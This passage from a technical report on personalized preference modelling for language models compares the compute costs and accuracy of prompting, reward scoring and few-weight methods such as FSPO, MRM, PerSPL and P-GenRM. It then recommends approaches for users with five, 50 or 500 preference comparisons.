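Methods that keep comparisons in the prompt need more compute and memory as a user's history grows. A question with two 250-word responses to compare takes about 680 tokens. Five such comparisons take about 3,400 tokens, 50 take 34,000 and 500 take 340,000. A cache of the model's internal state would grow at the same rate.

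Methods that only score responses require extra computation that the table leaves out, because the language model has to generate several candidates or developers have to train it against the personal rewards. Choosing the best of 16 responses of 330 tokens means generating about 5,300 tokens for one answer. FSPO would process roughly as many input tokens for eight comparisons and then generate a single response. Processing input is usually faster than generating output because a model can process input tokens in parallel.

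Scoring can also take a lot of computation. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, scoring a set of responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as generating them. The small ranking network cut scoring time by a factor of about 10,000 because it reuses representations from the language model.

A model that writes out its reasoning is slower than one that outputs only a number, but it can still be faster than a larger prompted model. P-GenRM judged the whole Chatbot Arena test set in 14 minutes on eight A100 chips, or 23 minutes with 24 evaluations per comparison. The prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama took 39 minutes on the same hardware and was less accurate.

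### Five, 50 or 500 comparisons

With about five comparisons per user, a good pooled model is the safest choice. In simulated tests, FSPO did no better than pooled IPO with four examples or fewer, and MRM gained only half a point on PRISM. P-GenRM's results with three comparisons are the best evidence for personalizing with so little data, at least on real people's choices. Developers who have comparisons from many identifiable users could train a model like P-GenRM and keep it if it beats the pooled one. Developers without that data could put the user's comparisons in the prompt of a strong current model, though the closest evidence for this is o3's results.

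With 50 comparisons from each new user, the evidence favors fitting a few weights on shared basis functions. LoRe, MRM and PerSPL all beat the pooled model on Reddit TLDR, the only test here with real people and this much data from each new user. The true advantage is probably closer to two points than to the rerun's five or six. Prompting with 50 comparisons would take about 34,000 tokens, and none of these studies tests prompting with that many.

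By that point, these few weights may already capture most of what they can. On HelpSteer2, increasing the support set from 10 to 50 comparisons raised PerSPL's accuracy from 65.5% to 66.0%. Its lead over MRM also grew by half a point, so MRM's accuracy did not change.

The accuracy tests on new users stop at 50 comparisons per user, so any recommendation for a user with 500 is an extrapolation. That much data could support more basis functions or a small adapter fine-tuned from the pooled model. Fine-tuning is more attractive here because it isn't limited to tastes that other users share, and one training run serves many later requests. Developers should hold back some of the comparisons to check for overfitting. With 100 held-out comparisons and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so they would need to average results over many users to detect a small improvement.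 Reddit TLDR has enough data per labeler for researchers to run this test with real people.
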